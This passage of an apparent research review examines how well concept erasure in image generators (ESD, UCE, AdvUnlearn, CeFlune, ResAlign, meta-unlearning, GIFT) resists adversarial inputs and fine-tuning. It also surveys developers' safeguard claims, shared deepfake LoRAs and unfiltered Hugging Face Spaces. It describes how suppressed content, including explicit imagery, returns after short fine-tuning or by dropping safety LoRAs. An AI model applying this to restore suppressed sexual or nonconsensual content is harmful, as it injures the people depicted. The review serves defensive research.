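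Siddiqui and colleagues also found that resistance to relearning correlates with how far the edited weights are from the original ones, and with whether networks on the straight line between the two still perform well. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues from work on language models that distance alone is a poor guide, because an edit can move the weights far by changing ones that the retained knowledge needs. It predicts that an edit will last if it changes the weights that matter to the forgotten material and spares the others. UCE, whose narrow edits proved comparatively durable, may be an example in image generators.

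The closest measurement in an image generator comes from *Erased but Recoverable*, in which Li and colleagues compare attention heads. Their comparison can't distinguish heads that returned to their original state from heads that the edit never changed. Researchers could separate the two by recording one model's weights before the edit, after it and after fine-tuning on unrelated photographs, then measuring how far fine-tuning moved the weights back towards their original values or further away. Fine-tuning an unedited copy in the same way would show how much of that movement is unrelated to the edit.

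## Trials of edits designed to last

Standard edits such as ESD and UCE train only on the model as it is, using a limited set of prompts. Suriyakumar and colleagues and *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) both found that fine-tuning on harmless pictures can bring the erased concept back. Some newer edits are designed to withstand changed inputs, such as wordings or starting noise that the edit never covered, and others are designed to withstand changed weights. Resisting changed inputs doesn't imply resisting changed weights. In one comparison, the edit that best resisted changed inputs let a suppressed style return completely within 100 steps of fine-tuning.

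### Training against difficult inputs

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for inputs that still produce the concept and updates the weights so that those inputs stop working. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which applies this method to the text encoder. STEREO works in two stages, and AEGIS needs no data on retained concepts.

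Li, Liu and colleagues ran all three methods and their own, CeFlune, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. (Their paper also describes NeurErase, a different method.) They suppressed explicit content, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, one at a time. The third column averages the results from five automated searches for difficult inputs.

| Method | Target detected, ordinary prompts | Target detected, difficult inputs | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
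|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 85.8% | – | 25.75 |
| UCE | 31.3% | 61.4% | 25.65 |
| ESD | 14.0% | 52.7% | 24.99 |
| AEGIS | 25.2% | 59.1% | 24.40 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.5% | 30.1% | 25.25 |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 28.1% | 24.74 |
| CeFlune | 3.2% | 23.7% | 24.57 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO failed about half as often as UCE and ESD on difficult inputs, but the concept still appeared in more than a quarter of cases. AEGIS did worse than ESD on every measure here. That result comes from a single laboratory's run, so better settings might change it.

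Tests on specific retained concepts show more damage than the CLIP scores on ordinary captions do. STEREO preserved retained concepts much less well than UCE in tests by Lu and colleagues, and so did AdvUnlearn in tests by Saha and colleagues. Adversarial training can also be slow. Removing parachutes took 53 hours with AdvUnlearn, three and a half hours with ESD and less than two seconds with UCE.

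### Silenced neurons that become active again

In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) offered an early explanation of why edits fail on difficult inputs. They compared each neuron's activity in the original model and in a model edited with ESD. In each layer, they labelled the five neurons whose activity had fallen most as "concept neurons". In the edited model, difficult inputs changed the activity of these neurons more than that of other neurons. In their example images, neurons that ESD had silenced became active again as the concept returned.

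This fits the idea that ESD leaves the mechanism for generating a concept in place. However, the selection favours neurons whose activity varies a lot, and these may respond strongly to any change of input. Comparing them with equally variable neurons unrelated to the concept would test this.

Their method, P-ESD, keeps ESD's target but deletes weights instead of adjusting them:

$$\min_{M\in\{0,1\}^p}\;\mathbb E\,\big\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*\odot M}(x_t,c,t)-y\big\rVert_2^2$$

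Here $y$ is the noise prediction that ESD trains towards, $\theta^*$ lists the model's $p$ original weights, and $M$ contains a 0 or 1 for each weight. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a 0 deletes the weight. During training, the entries of $M$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and the program rounds them at the end. For explicit content, P-ESD deleted about one weight in 80,000, roughly a hundredth of the share that ConceptPrune deletes.

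The reasoning is that a difficult input can reactivate a neuron through a weakened connection but not through a deleted one. Yang and colleagues deleted individual weights rather than switching off whole neurons because a neuron may serve several concepts. When they instead switched off the most affected neuron in each layer, FID (lower is better) rose from 14.3 to 17.3, whereas P-ESD scored 13.6.

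With ordinary prompts, P-ESD reduced detection of Van Gogh's style to 0%, compared with 16% for ESD. With difficult inputs, the style appeared in 10% to 14% of P-ESD's images. The benefit was smaller for objects. Across four objects and two kinds of search, difficult inputs restored the object in an average of 24.5% of cases for ESD, 18.0% for P-ESD and 16.0% for UCE, which has no special protection.

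The experiments above changed only the models' inputs, but further training can also undo an edit. After a model was pruned with ConceptPrune to remove Van Gogh's style, the style returned within 100 steps of LoRA training, so deleting weights doesn't by itself make an edit durable.

### CeFlune

CeFlune is adapted from a brain imaging procedure in which researchers find the regions involved in a task by comparing activity during the task with activity at rest. In CeFlune, a prompt such as "parachute" serves as the task and empty text serves as rest.

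It measures whole linear modules, each consisting of a weight matrix and its offsets. Li, Liu and colleagues call a module a "Unit Neuron", although it contains many ordinary neurons. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 264 of them. At each denoising step, a module's activity score is $\psi(\text{output})-\psi(\text{input})$, where

$$\psi(h)=(\text{share of entries of } h \text{ that are not almost zero})\times\sum_n\frac{|h_n|}{\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

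The sum leaves out near-zero entries. CeFlune averages the scores over 60 seeds, which gives one activity curve for the concept prompt and one for empty text. It then uses Spearman's rank correlation to test whether the two curves tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation is not statistically significant ($p\ge0.05$), CeFlune selects the module. For parachutes, it selected six modules, which together hold about 1% of the model's weights.

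CeFlune then retrains only those modules, for 600 steps. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the original model's predictions with the concept's name and with empty text. Four loss terms shape the new prediction:

- The first moves it towards a target like ESD's.
- The second preserves whatever lies at right angles to $\Delta$.
- The third penalises any remaining movement along $\Delta$.
- The fourth keeps the selected modules' activity scores close to their values for empty text.

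Removing the third term raises the target's detection rate the most, from 3.2% to 28.4%. The rate rises to only 6.8% without the fourth term, which is the only one that uses the activity scores.

#### Suppression and damage

CeFlune failed seriously on one of six concepts, which is not apparent from its average CLIP score. After CeFlune removed parachutes, the score on ordinary captions fell from 25.75 to 19.58, while it stayed above 25 for the other five concepts. Li, Liu and colleagues use the parachute edit to argue that retraining six modules is enough. CPE, which adds small gated modules to the generator, also removed every parachute and scored 25.85.

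Suppression was weaker on some other models. The target remained in about 7% of images on FLUX.1, 23% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 25% on Stable Diffusion XL. When the researchers removed five concepts together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, churches still appeared in 33% of images.

To test the effect on similar concepts, the researchers removed Van Gogh's style and generated images in the styles of five other painters. A classifier recognised those styles in 77.2% of images, compared with 93.8% before the edit and 72.8% with AdvUnlearn. But the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 31.5 to 24.9, while AdvUnlearn scored 29.9. The classifier counts a style as present if the painter's name is among its ten best guesses, so an image can pass even if it matches its prompt poorly. The researchers' conclusion that related concepts remain largely intact is therefore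 too generous.

#### Restoring the style by fine-tuning

Li, Liu and colleagues also ran their Van Gogh LoRA test on CeFlune, training on pictures generated by the unedited model. Before this training, a detector found the style in 1% of CeFlune's images. After 50 steps it found the style in 93.5%, and after 100 steps in all of them. Of the six edits tested, only CeFlune's reached 100%, though four others ended between 81.5% and 98.5%.

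This result is not surprising, because CeFlune's objective does not account for later training. AdvUnlearn, which held up best, may have had an advantage because the LoRA changed only the U-Net and not the text encoder, which AdvUnlearn edits. The researchers suggest that being able to restore a concept easily could be useful if the reason for suppressing it no longer applies.

#### Do the selected modules belong to the concept?

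The activity score mainly reflects how evenly a module's activity is spread over the entries of its output, not how strongly the module responds, because dividing by $\lVert h\rVert_2$ removes overall size. Outputs of (3, 4) and (30, 40), for example, both get a score of 1.4. The rank correlation discards more information. If a concept raised a module's score by the same amount at every step, the two curves would correlate perfectly and CeFlune would not select the module.

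The selection rule also treats a lack of correlation as a response to the concept, but two flat, noisy curves can be uncorrelated even if the concept doesn't affect the module. Because the comparison is with empty text, the rule can select a module that responds to any noun. ConceptPrune's object prompts have the same problem.

The paper's own results suggest that different concepts share modules. Li, Liu and colleagues located modules for 40 concepts and measured overlap as the number of modules two concepts share, divided by the number selected for at least one of them. Some pairs from different categories reached 0.71, which for two sets of six means five modules in common. When the researchers replaced the selected modules' outputs with those for empty text, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell to 17.45, so many ordinary pictures evidently depend on these modules.

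The selection is also sensitive to the seeds. Modules chosen with 20 seeds had an average overlap of 0.45 with those chosen with all 60, and using 50 seeds raised this to 0.83. These figures overstate the selection's stability because the smaller samples were part of the 60. Comparing two separate sets of 60 seeds would be a fairer test.

The best evidence for the rule is a comparison with randomly chosen modules, a control that most localisation studies lack. Retraining the modules CeFlune chose left the target in 3.2% of images, compared with 32.9% for the same number of random modules and 25.5% for random modules with about the same number of weights. The rule therefore selects good places to edit, but they may be good for almost any concept. Removing parachutes by retraining the modules selected for churches would show how much the choice depends on the concept.

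### Simulating the fine-tuning during the edit

Methods that aim for durability simulate later fine-tuning during the edit, which makes the edit a two-level optimization problem. At each update, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model and measures how much of the concept has returned. It then adjusts the original weights so that less would return next time.

ResAlign is the most thoroughly tested example. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, minimise

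$$L(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\big[L(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L(\theta)\big]$$

$\theta$ denotes the edited weights and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ the weights after simulated fine-tuning. $L$ is low when the model predicts noise badly on pictures of the concept, and $R$ measures changes in its predictions for retained prompts. The bracketed term measures how much suppression fine-tuning undoes.

Suppose edit A has $L=-1.0$ before simulated fine-tuning and $-0.2$ after it, while edit B has $-0.9$ before and $-0.8$ after. If $\beta=0.5$ and both edits have the same $R$, A scores $-0.6$ and B scores $-0.85$. Training favours B, although A suppresses the concept better before fine-tuning.

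To improve $\theta$, the program has to work out how a change in the starting weights affects the weights after fine-tuning. Tracing this through every step would take too much memory. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution of

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second term keeps the solution near the starting point, as a short training run would. For a single weight, if $L_{\text{FT}}$ has curvature $h$, a change of 1 at the start leaves a change of $1/(1+\gamma h)$ at the end. With $\gamma=1$ and $h=1$, half of the change survives. ResAlign estimates the equivalent for millions of weights without storing the intermediate steps.

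The simulated runs last 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps. They differ in pictures, learning rate, optimiser and loss, and some use full fine-tuning while others use LoRA.

#### How well ResAlign held

In the main experiment, Li, Gu and colleagues suppressed explicit content in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained all the weights for 200 steps on one of two harmless picture collections, DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB. The table shows how often a detector flagged the generated images. It includes an earlier defence from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. That defence has two variants, and the table gives figures for the one that suppressed more.

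| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.0% | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

ResAlign held up far better than the others, though not perfectly. AdvUnlearn, which had resisted the Van Gogh LoRA best, lost most of its effect after training on DiffusionDB. DiffusionDB consists of pictures made with Stable Diffusion, so training on it may also make an edited model's output more like the original's.

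ResAlign's detection rate stayed low for up to 500 steps. It was at most 0.5% after four kinds of personalisation, including DreamBooth training on a dog, which the model learned about as well as an unedited one did. On Stable Diffusion XL, LoRA training raised the rate from 3.3% to between 4.4% and 5.9%.

Most of the benefit comes from varying the simulated training. Without any simulation, the detection rate after DreamBench++ was 22.7%, and simulating one fixed set-up lowered it only to 18.3%. Varying the pictures cut it to 3.2%, and also varying the settings cut it to 1.9%. The version without simulation is essentially gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retained concepts. Gradient ascent came closest to removing concepts in the tests by Lu and colleagues, but the 22.7% rate suggests that it isn't durable by itself.

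Li, Gu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small random amount, the average increase in $L$ is proportional to the sum of its curvatures in all directions, so minimising the increase should lead to a flat region where small changes do little harm. But real fine-tuning is not random, because it follows a gradient. $L$ is also the negative of an ordinary training loss, so its curvatures can be negative, and lowering their sum may make the region steeper.

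Protection weakens when the fine-tuning set contains the concept. Once a fifth of the images contained it, the concept was detected almost as often with most competing edits as with the unedited model. ResAlign's detection rate was lower but also rose. Li, Gu and colleagues consider perfect resistance difficult or even impossible, because someone can always teach the model the concept as a new task.

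ResAlign can also produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures for the suppressed concept and related prompts. Replacing gradient ascent with ESD's loss avoids this, but the detection rate with that loss was 6.1% before fine-tuning and up to 11.8% afterward. The experiments covered only explicit content, so it is unknown whether objects or styles would stay suppressed as well.

### Meta-unlearning

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulate fine-tuning on the suppressed concept itself. Their method adds a second objective to an existing edit:

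$$L_{\text{meta}}=-\ell(\theta_{\text{FT}};F)-\zeta\big[\ell(\theta_{\text{FT}};K)-\ell(\theta;K)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training error, $F$ is a set of pictures of the concept, $K$ is a set of pictures of retained concepts, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the second term. The first term rewards a large error on the concept even after fine-tuning. The second rewards damage to retained concepts, but only when someone trains the model on $F$.

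For one small fine-tuning step of size $\tau$, this is approximately

$$-\ell(\theta;F)+\tau\lVert g_F\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_F\cdot g_K$$

where $g_F$ and $g_K$ are the gradients of the error on the two sets. Shrinking $g_F$ slows relearning. Making $g_F\cdot g_K$ negative means that a step towards the concept is also a step away from related retained ones. If the product is −2 and $\tau$ is 0.1, learning the concept for one step raises the error on retained pictures by about 0.2. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction.

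They added the meta objective to six edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that suppressed explicit content. The table shows detection rates for four of these edits after further training. Each cell gives the rate for the plain edit first, then the rate for the edit with the meta objective. The unedited model's rate was 97.2%.

| Edit | Concept pictures, 50 steps | Concept pictures, 300 steps | Unrelated pictures, 300 steps |
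|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all weights | 32.4% / 2.1% | 55.6% / 33.1% | 14.8% / 5.6% |
| SDD | 33.1% / 20.4% | 54.2% / 48.6% | 18.3% / 7.7% |
| UCE | 36.6% / 24.6% | 36.6% / 25.4% | 26.8% / 4.2% |
| RECE | 16.2% / 7.0% | 22.5% / 13.4% | 7.7% / 5.6% |

With ESD, the meta objective slows relearning but does not stop it. It looks almost completely effective after 50 steps of fine-tuning, but by step 300 a third of the images contain the concept. It works better when the model is fine-tuned on unrelated pictures, although these showed only dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. When Li, Gu and colleagues tested meta-unlearning on more varied collections, the concept appeared in 11.3% of images after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 15.2% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

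Simulating more steps did not help in a test with a different ESD variant. Going from one step to five increased the detection rate after fine-tuning from 26.8% to 32.4%.

The effect on general quality was small and mixed. FID rose from 17.6 to 19.2 for UCE but fell from 21.4 to 18.5 for ESD on all weights. Gao and colleagues also suppressed SpongeBob, Snoopy and two painters' styles in Stable Diffusion XL. In their example images, the model with the plain edit relearned each concept within 100 steps, while the model edited with the meta objective did not. These examples are weak evidence of durability because they come without detection rates or longer training.

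### GIFT

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, also describe a two-level objective, but their method doesn't simulate relearning. It solves

$$\min_{\psi\subset\theta^*} L_{\text{immunise}}(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{prior}}(\theta)$$

The inner problem trains the U-Net on pictures of retained concepts. The outer problem changes only the cross-attention weights $\psi$, increasing the error on the target concept and pushing the network's activations towards random noise with the same average and spread. Pushing the activations towards noise should leave less information for later training to recover.

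In practice, GIFT alternates between the two kinds of update. The derivation yields an extra term that makes the outer update depend on the inner one, but alternating training produces such a term whenever one update starts from the result of another. The term doesn't predict what fine-tuning will do. One advantage is that the edit isn't tied to a particular fine-tuning method.

Abdalla and colleagues tested 26 objects and ten artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each artist, they generated 40 pictures, used half in the edit, and then trained the edited model on the other half. A model edited with ESD regained Van Gogh's style by step 100 of this training. GIFT blocked the style until about step 600. After that, the model produced near copies of the training pictures but didn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. This protection is only partial, since an owner may want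 to prevent copies of the paintings.

IMMA, an earlier method that does simulate training on the target, produced noise throughout the Van Gogh test. It also damaged the model's ability to draw and learn other subjects much more than GIFT did. For objects, GIFT resisted relearning about as well as IMMA, as measured by CLIP score.

The two halves of each picture set came from the same generator and similar prompts, which makes the test easier than one with new pictures. The results are similarity scores and example images, so they don't show how often a viewer would recognise the style. Abdalla and colleagues suppressed one concept at a time and acknowledge that suppression may degrade retained concepts that look like the target.

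### How much fine-tuning each trial allowed

| Trial | Training pictures | Steps | State of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | Van Gogh's style | 100 | In 93.5% of images at step 50, all at step 100 |
| Meta-unlearning | The concept | 50–300 | In 13% to 49% of images at step 300, for the four edits above |
| Meta-unlearning | Five unrelated subjects | 50–300 | In 4% to 8% at step 300, for the same edits |
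| ResAlign | Two harmless collections | 200, with a run to 500 | In 2% to 7% at step 200 |
| GIFT | 20 pictures per artist | 1,300 | Blocked to about step 600, then near copies |

ESD with the meta objective would have seemed almost immune to relearning if Gao and colleagues had stopped after 50 steps, and GIFT would have seemed to block Van Gogh's style completely if Abdalla and colleagues had stopped at 500. ResAlign's tests ran well beyond the 30 steps of its longest simulation, which is good evidence that its protection extends past the training it simulated. But they were shorter than the 1,000 steps that Suriyakumar and colleagues used to bring back concepts after standard edits. The full training sequence in *The Illusion of Unlearning* used 4,000 images, counting repeats, compared with 200 in ResAlign's 200-step test at one image per step.

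Step counts are also an incomplete measure, because the CeFlune test used a learning rate ten times as high as the main ResAlign and meta-unlearning tests, so each step could change the trained weights more. ResAlign held up in separate LoRA tests with learning rates up to 100 times its usual one, with a detection rate of at most 6.9%.

A long test can also mislead if the edit has made the model hard to train on anything. Researchers should check that the same fine-tuning teaches a harmless subject, as Li, Gu and colleagues did with the dog. None of these trials included a model that had never known the concept, so they can't show why Van Gogh's style was still absent after 600 steps. GIFT may have made the style harder to learn than it was originally, or this training set and learning rate may just teach any new style slowly.

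## What released models and their variants show

In a laboratory trial, the researchers know which concept an edit suppressed and how well it worked before fine-tuning. Outsiders rarely know either about a model that a company has released for download, so they have to rely on the developers' statements and on studies of what users have built with the models.

### What developers say they suppress

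Developers describe three kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data so the model sees few examples of a concept, training the model further to suppress the concept (a form of concept ablation), and supplying separate filters that check prompts or finished pictures.

The most detailed account concerns the FLUX.2 family. In the model card for its largest open version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company says it removed sexual content and known abuse images of children from the training data. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress "certain concepts", with the stated aim of preventing sexual images made without a person's consent and sexual images of children. For copyrighted material, the company mentions only filters. It doesn't claim in the card to have suppressed objects, artists' styles or characters in the weights, though these are the concepts that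 laboratory experiments mostly target.

The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires users to run filters or review images by hand, and the company may check known deployers at random. The smallest FLUX.2 models use the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement.

Black Forest Labs also encourages users to fine-tune these models. The card for one of the small ones, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, repeats the statements about filtered data and suppressed concepts. A help page, Black Forest Labs' *Can I run or fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] locally?* (2026), recommends starting from the base versions when fine-tuning. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a newer open model, with a base version meant for fine-tuning and support for LoRA training from the first day. In a training data summary for the EU, Black Forest Labs (2026) describes the image collections behind FLUX 3 as safety-filtered.

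Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports test results for FLUX.2. An outside firm, Cinder, tried about 3,800 prompts, some with pictures attached, and human raters judged the output. Training after the initial, filtered stage cut the number of successful attempts by 77% to 98%. Some FLUX.2 models were also distilled to make them smaller or faster, which could account for part of this reduction. The company gives no absolute rates with these percentages, so a 77% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of prompts to 11.5%, or from 2% to about 0.5%.

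Black Forest Labs acknowledges that this evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. It predicts that its safeguards will increase the expertise, data and computing power needed to get round them.

Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, gives less detail about changes to the weights. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the company describes classifiers that filter training data and "fine-tuning and safety LoRAs" applied to the model. If tests before release reveal a harmful capability, the company fine-tunes the model again to remove the concept. A safety LoRA protects a downloaded model only if the developer has merged it into the weights; otherwise, users can leave the file out.

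In the model card for *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, one of its newer models, Stability AI mentions filtered data and unspecified safeguards, and warns that the model may still produce some harmful content. The company's use policy also applies to people who fine-tune the model, but this doesn't change what the weights can produce. According to Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, the filters on prompts and finished images run on the company's hosted services.

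In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI commits to keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data. This is presumably because a model is less likely to combine two subjects if it learns them from separate collections. Black Forest Labs notes that a user might combine lawful features into an unlawful image, and hopes that filtering will help prevent this. Neither company gives separate figures for how well its safeguards suppress combinations.

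Ideogram, a Canadian company, released the weights of Ideogram 4 in June 2026. Ideogram's *Safety* describes filtered data, further training to make sexual content less likely, and filters for prompts and images. The filters need access to an outside moderation service, and without it the program runs with no screening. The document contains no test results. In a press release, Ideogram (2026) invites businesses to fine-tune the model on their own pictures.

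As of December 2026, none of these three developers appears to have published a test of whether its suppression survives fine-tuning.

Filtering a released model's training data could suppress a concept more durably than laboratory edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4, because a model trained on few examples of the concept has less for later fine-tuning to restore. The benefit depends on how thorough the filter was, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 still generated explicit images despite its filtered data.

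### How many variants users share

Users publish fine-tuned variants on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied variants that depict real people. They used the names, tags and descriptions that uploaders had written and, for ethical reasons, generated no images.

On Civitai, they found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four-fifths were LoRAs. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when the first FLUX models appeared, and reached almost 2,400 in December. A few people account for much of the total. One user had uploaded 975 variants, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

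The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on the two sites, leaving out those with few downloads. They labelled each by hand.

| | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Depicts a real person | 810 (7.4%) | 1,271 (29.2%) |
| Name indicates sexual content | 411 (3.7%) | 208 (4.8%) |
| Both | 127 (1.2%) | 130 (3.0%) |
| Share of Civitai downloads, real people | 8.5% | 21% |
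| Share of Civitai downloads, sexual content | 3.4% | 12% |

About 96% of the variants that depict real people depict women. Roughly 16% of all the variants fall into at least one of the two categories.

The labels probably miss some sexual variants. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that uploaders may disguise a variant's purpose to comply with a site's rules. The download figures aren't directly comparable, because Civitai reports lifetime totals and Hugging Face reports monthly ones. Neither figure shows how many images people made with the variants.

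The number of variants on a site can change quickly when rules change. The Oxford study labelled only 197 variants on Hugging Face as depicting real people. In July 2025, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 variants there after Civitai banned them. The two counts used different methods, but the re-uploads show that a ban on one site may only move variants elsewhere.

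No study appears to have measured what share of variants restore content that the original developer had suppressed. The Oxford figures can't provide that share. A variant that depicts a particular person may add someone the original model never learned to generate. A sexual variant of an early Stable Diffusion model may only make it easier to produce content that the original could already generate. The study's FLUX variants derive from FLUX.1, whereas the detailed statements about suppression concern the later FLUX.2.

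### Missing filters and capable models

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined filters and models separately. It covers Spaces, small applications on Hugging Face that let people run a model in a web browser. In June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. Using a language model to analyze the source code of those that produce images or video, they found checks on the output in 3% of these Spaces and checks on the prompt or input picture in none.

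This method could miss checks that run outside the Space's code, such as those in a service it calls. The 3% figure also doesn't measure compliance with the FLUX licence, because the Spaces run models from many developers.

A missing filter matters less if the model itself can't produce the content. To test this, the researchers gave nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces the same plain prompt to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven produced the edit. The test used only this prompt, so it shows that those seven models can make such edits but not how often they do. The other two might also produce the edit with another random seed.

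The test also doesn't show whether anyone had tried to suppress this content in the seven models, or whether later training had undone any suppression. Bouchaud and Semenzin did not compare the models with earlier versions. Two invented cases show why such a comparison matters. In both, a public application without a filter draws a certain cartoon character in 40% of images.

| Invented case | Original model, filter on | Original model, filter off | Variant, filter off |
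|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 2% | 40% |

Testing only the application gives 40% in both cases, but the causes differ. In case A, the original weights never suppressed the character, and the application fails because it lacks the filter. In case B, the original weights suppressed the character well, but the variant's training restored the character or taught it again.

Image-editing models also let the user supply a picture. FLUX.2 [dev], for example, can copy a character, object or style from a reference picture without further training. A model edited to suppress a character might therefore draw it only because the user supplied a picture of it. The same can happen in laboratory probes that give a model a half-finished picture of the suppressed concept.

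In a separate experiment, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message to every request, and collected 1,081 different requests in a week. A vision-language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the submitted picture. The researchers regard 73% as a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual requests. But some visitors may have reworded a request after the error message, which would inflate the figure if people with sexual requests tried more often. The researchers kept no information about users, so they can't count people instead of requests. The experiment generated no images, so it measures demand and provides no evidence about suppression in any model.

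In August 2026, AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Researchers could begin to distinguish cases like A and B by running a tool like this on both the original models and the Spaces built from them.

### Why shared variants are poor evidence of resurgence

People usually train a variant to produce a particular person, character or style, using pictures that show it. Like laboratory training on a suppressed concept, this can succeed even if the original model retained nothing of the subject. The thousands of variants that depict real people therefore show that users can teach these models new content, but not that the content was already in the weights.

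A study that relies on names and descriptions to classify variants would miss resurgence after unrelated training. Suppose a user trains a LoRA on watercolour landscapes, and the model also starts to draw a cartoon character that its developer had suppressed. The uploader would describe the LoRA as a watercolour style and might never notice the character, so the study would put the LoRA among the 84% of variants in neither category.

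Sharing sites also show mainly the successful attempts to undo a suppression, with no record of the failures. A thousand variants that draw a suppressed character could come from 1,100 attempts, which would mean the suppression was easy to undo, or from 10,000, which would mean it usually held.

A small number of variants isn't good evidence of durability either. In March 2026, the card for FLUX.2 [dev] listed only 19 fine-tuned models and 16 adapters (add-ons such as LoRAs), although users had downloaded the model more than 223,000 times in a month. Its suppression might have discouraged some people from making variants, but so might its 32 billion parameters, which make fine-tuning expensive, or its non-commercial licence.

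Laboratory experiments that fine-tune models on unrelated pictures avoid these problems because researchers choose the edit and the training set, and measure the detection rate before and after. But most of these experiments used old versions of Stable Diffusion and published editing methods. They don't show how well FLUX.2's suppression would survive fine-tuning, or how often the variants people download bring back a suppressed concept.

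Researchers could measure how often harmless style LoRAs bring back a suppressed concept, and they wouldn't need to train anything. LoRAs are separate files, so a model with documented suppression could be run with and without each LoRA in a random sample, using the same prompts and seeds and no filters. If the suppressed concept appeared more often with a LoRA attached, researchers would still need to check that the LoRA's training pictures didn't contain it. They should also measure a concept that the developer never suppressed, such as bicycles, because a LoRA might make the model follow all prompts more closely.
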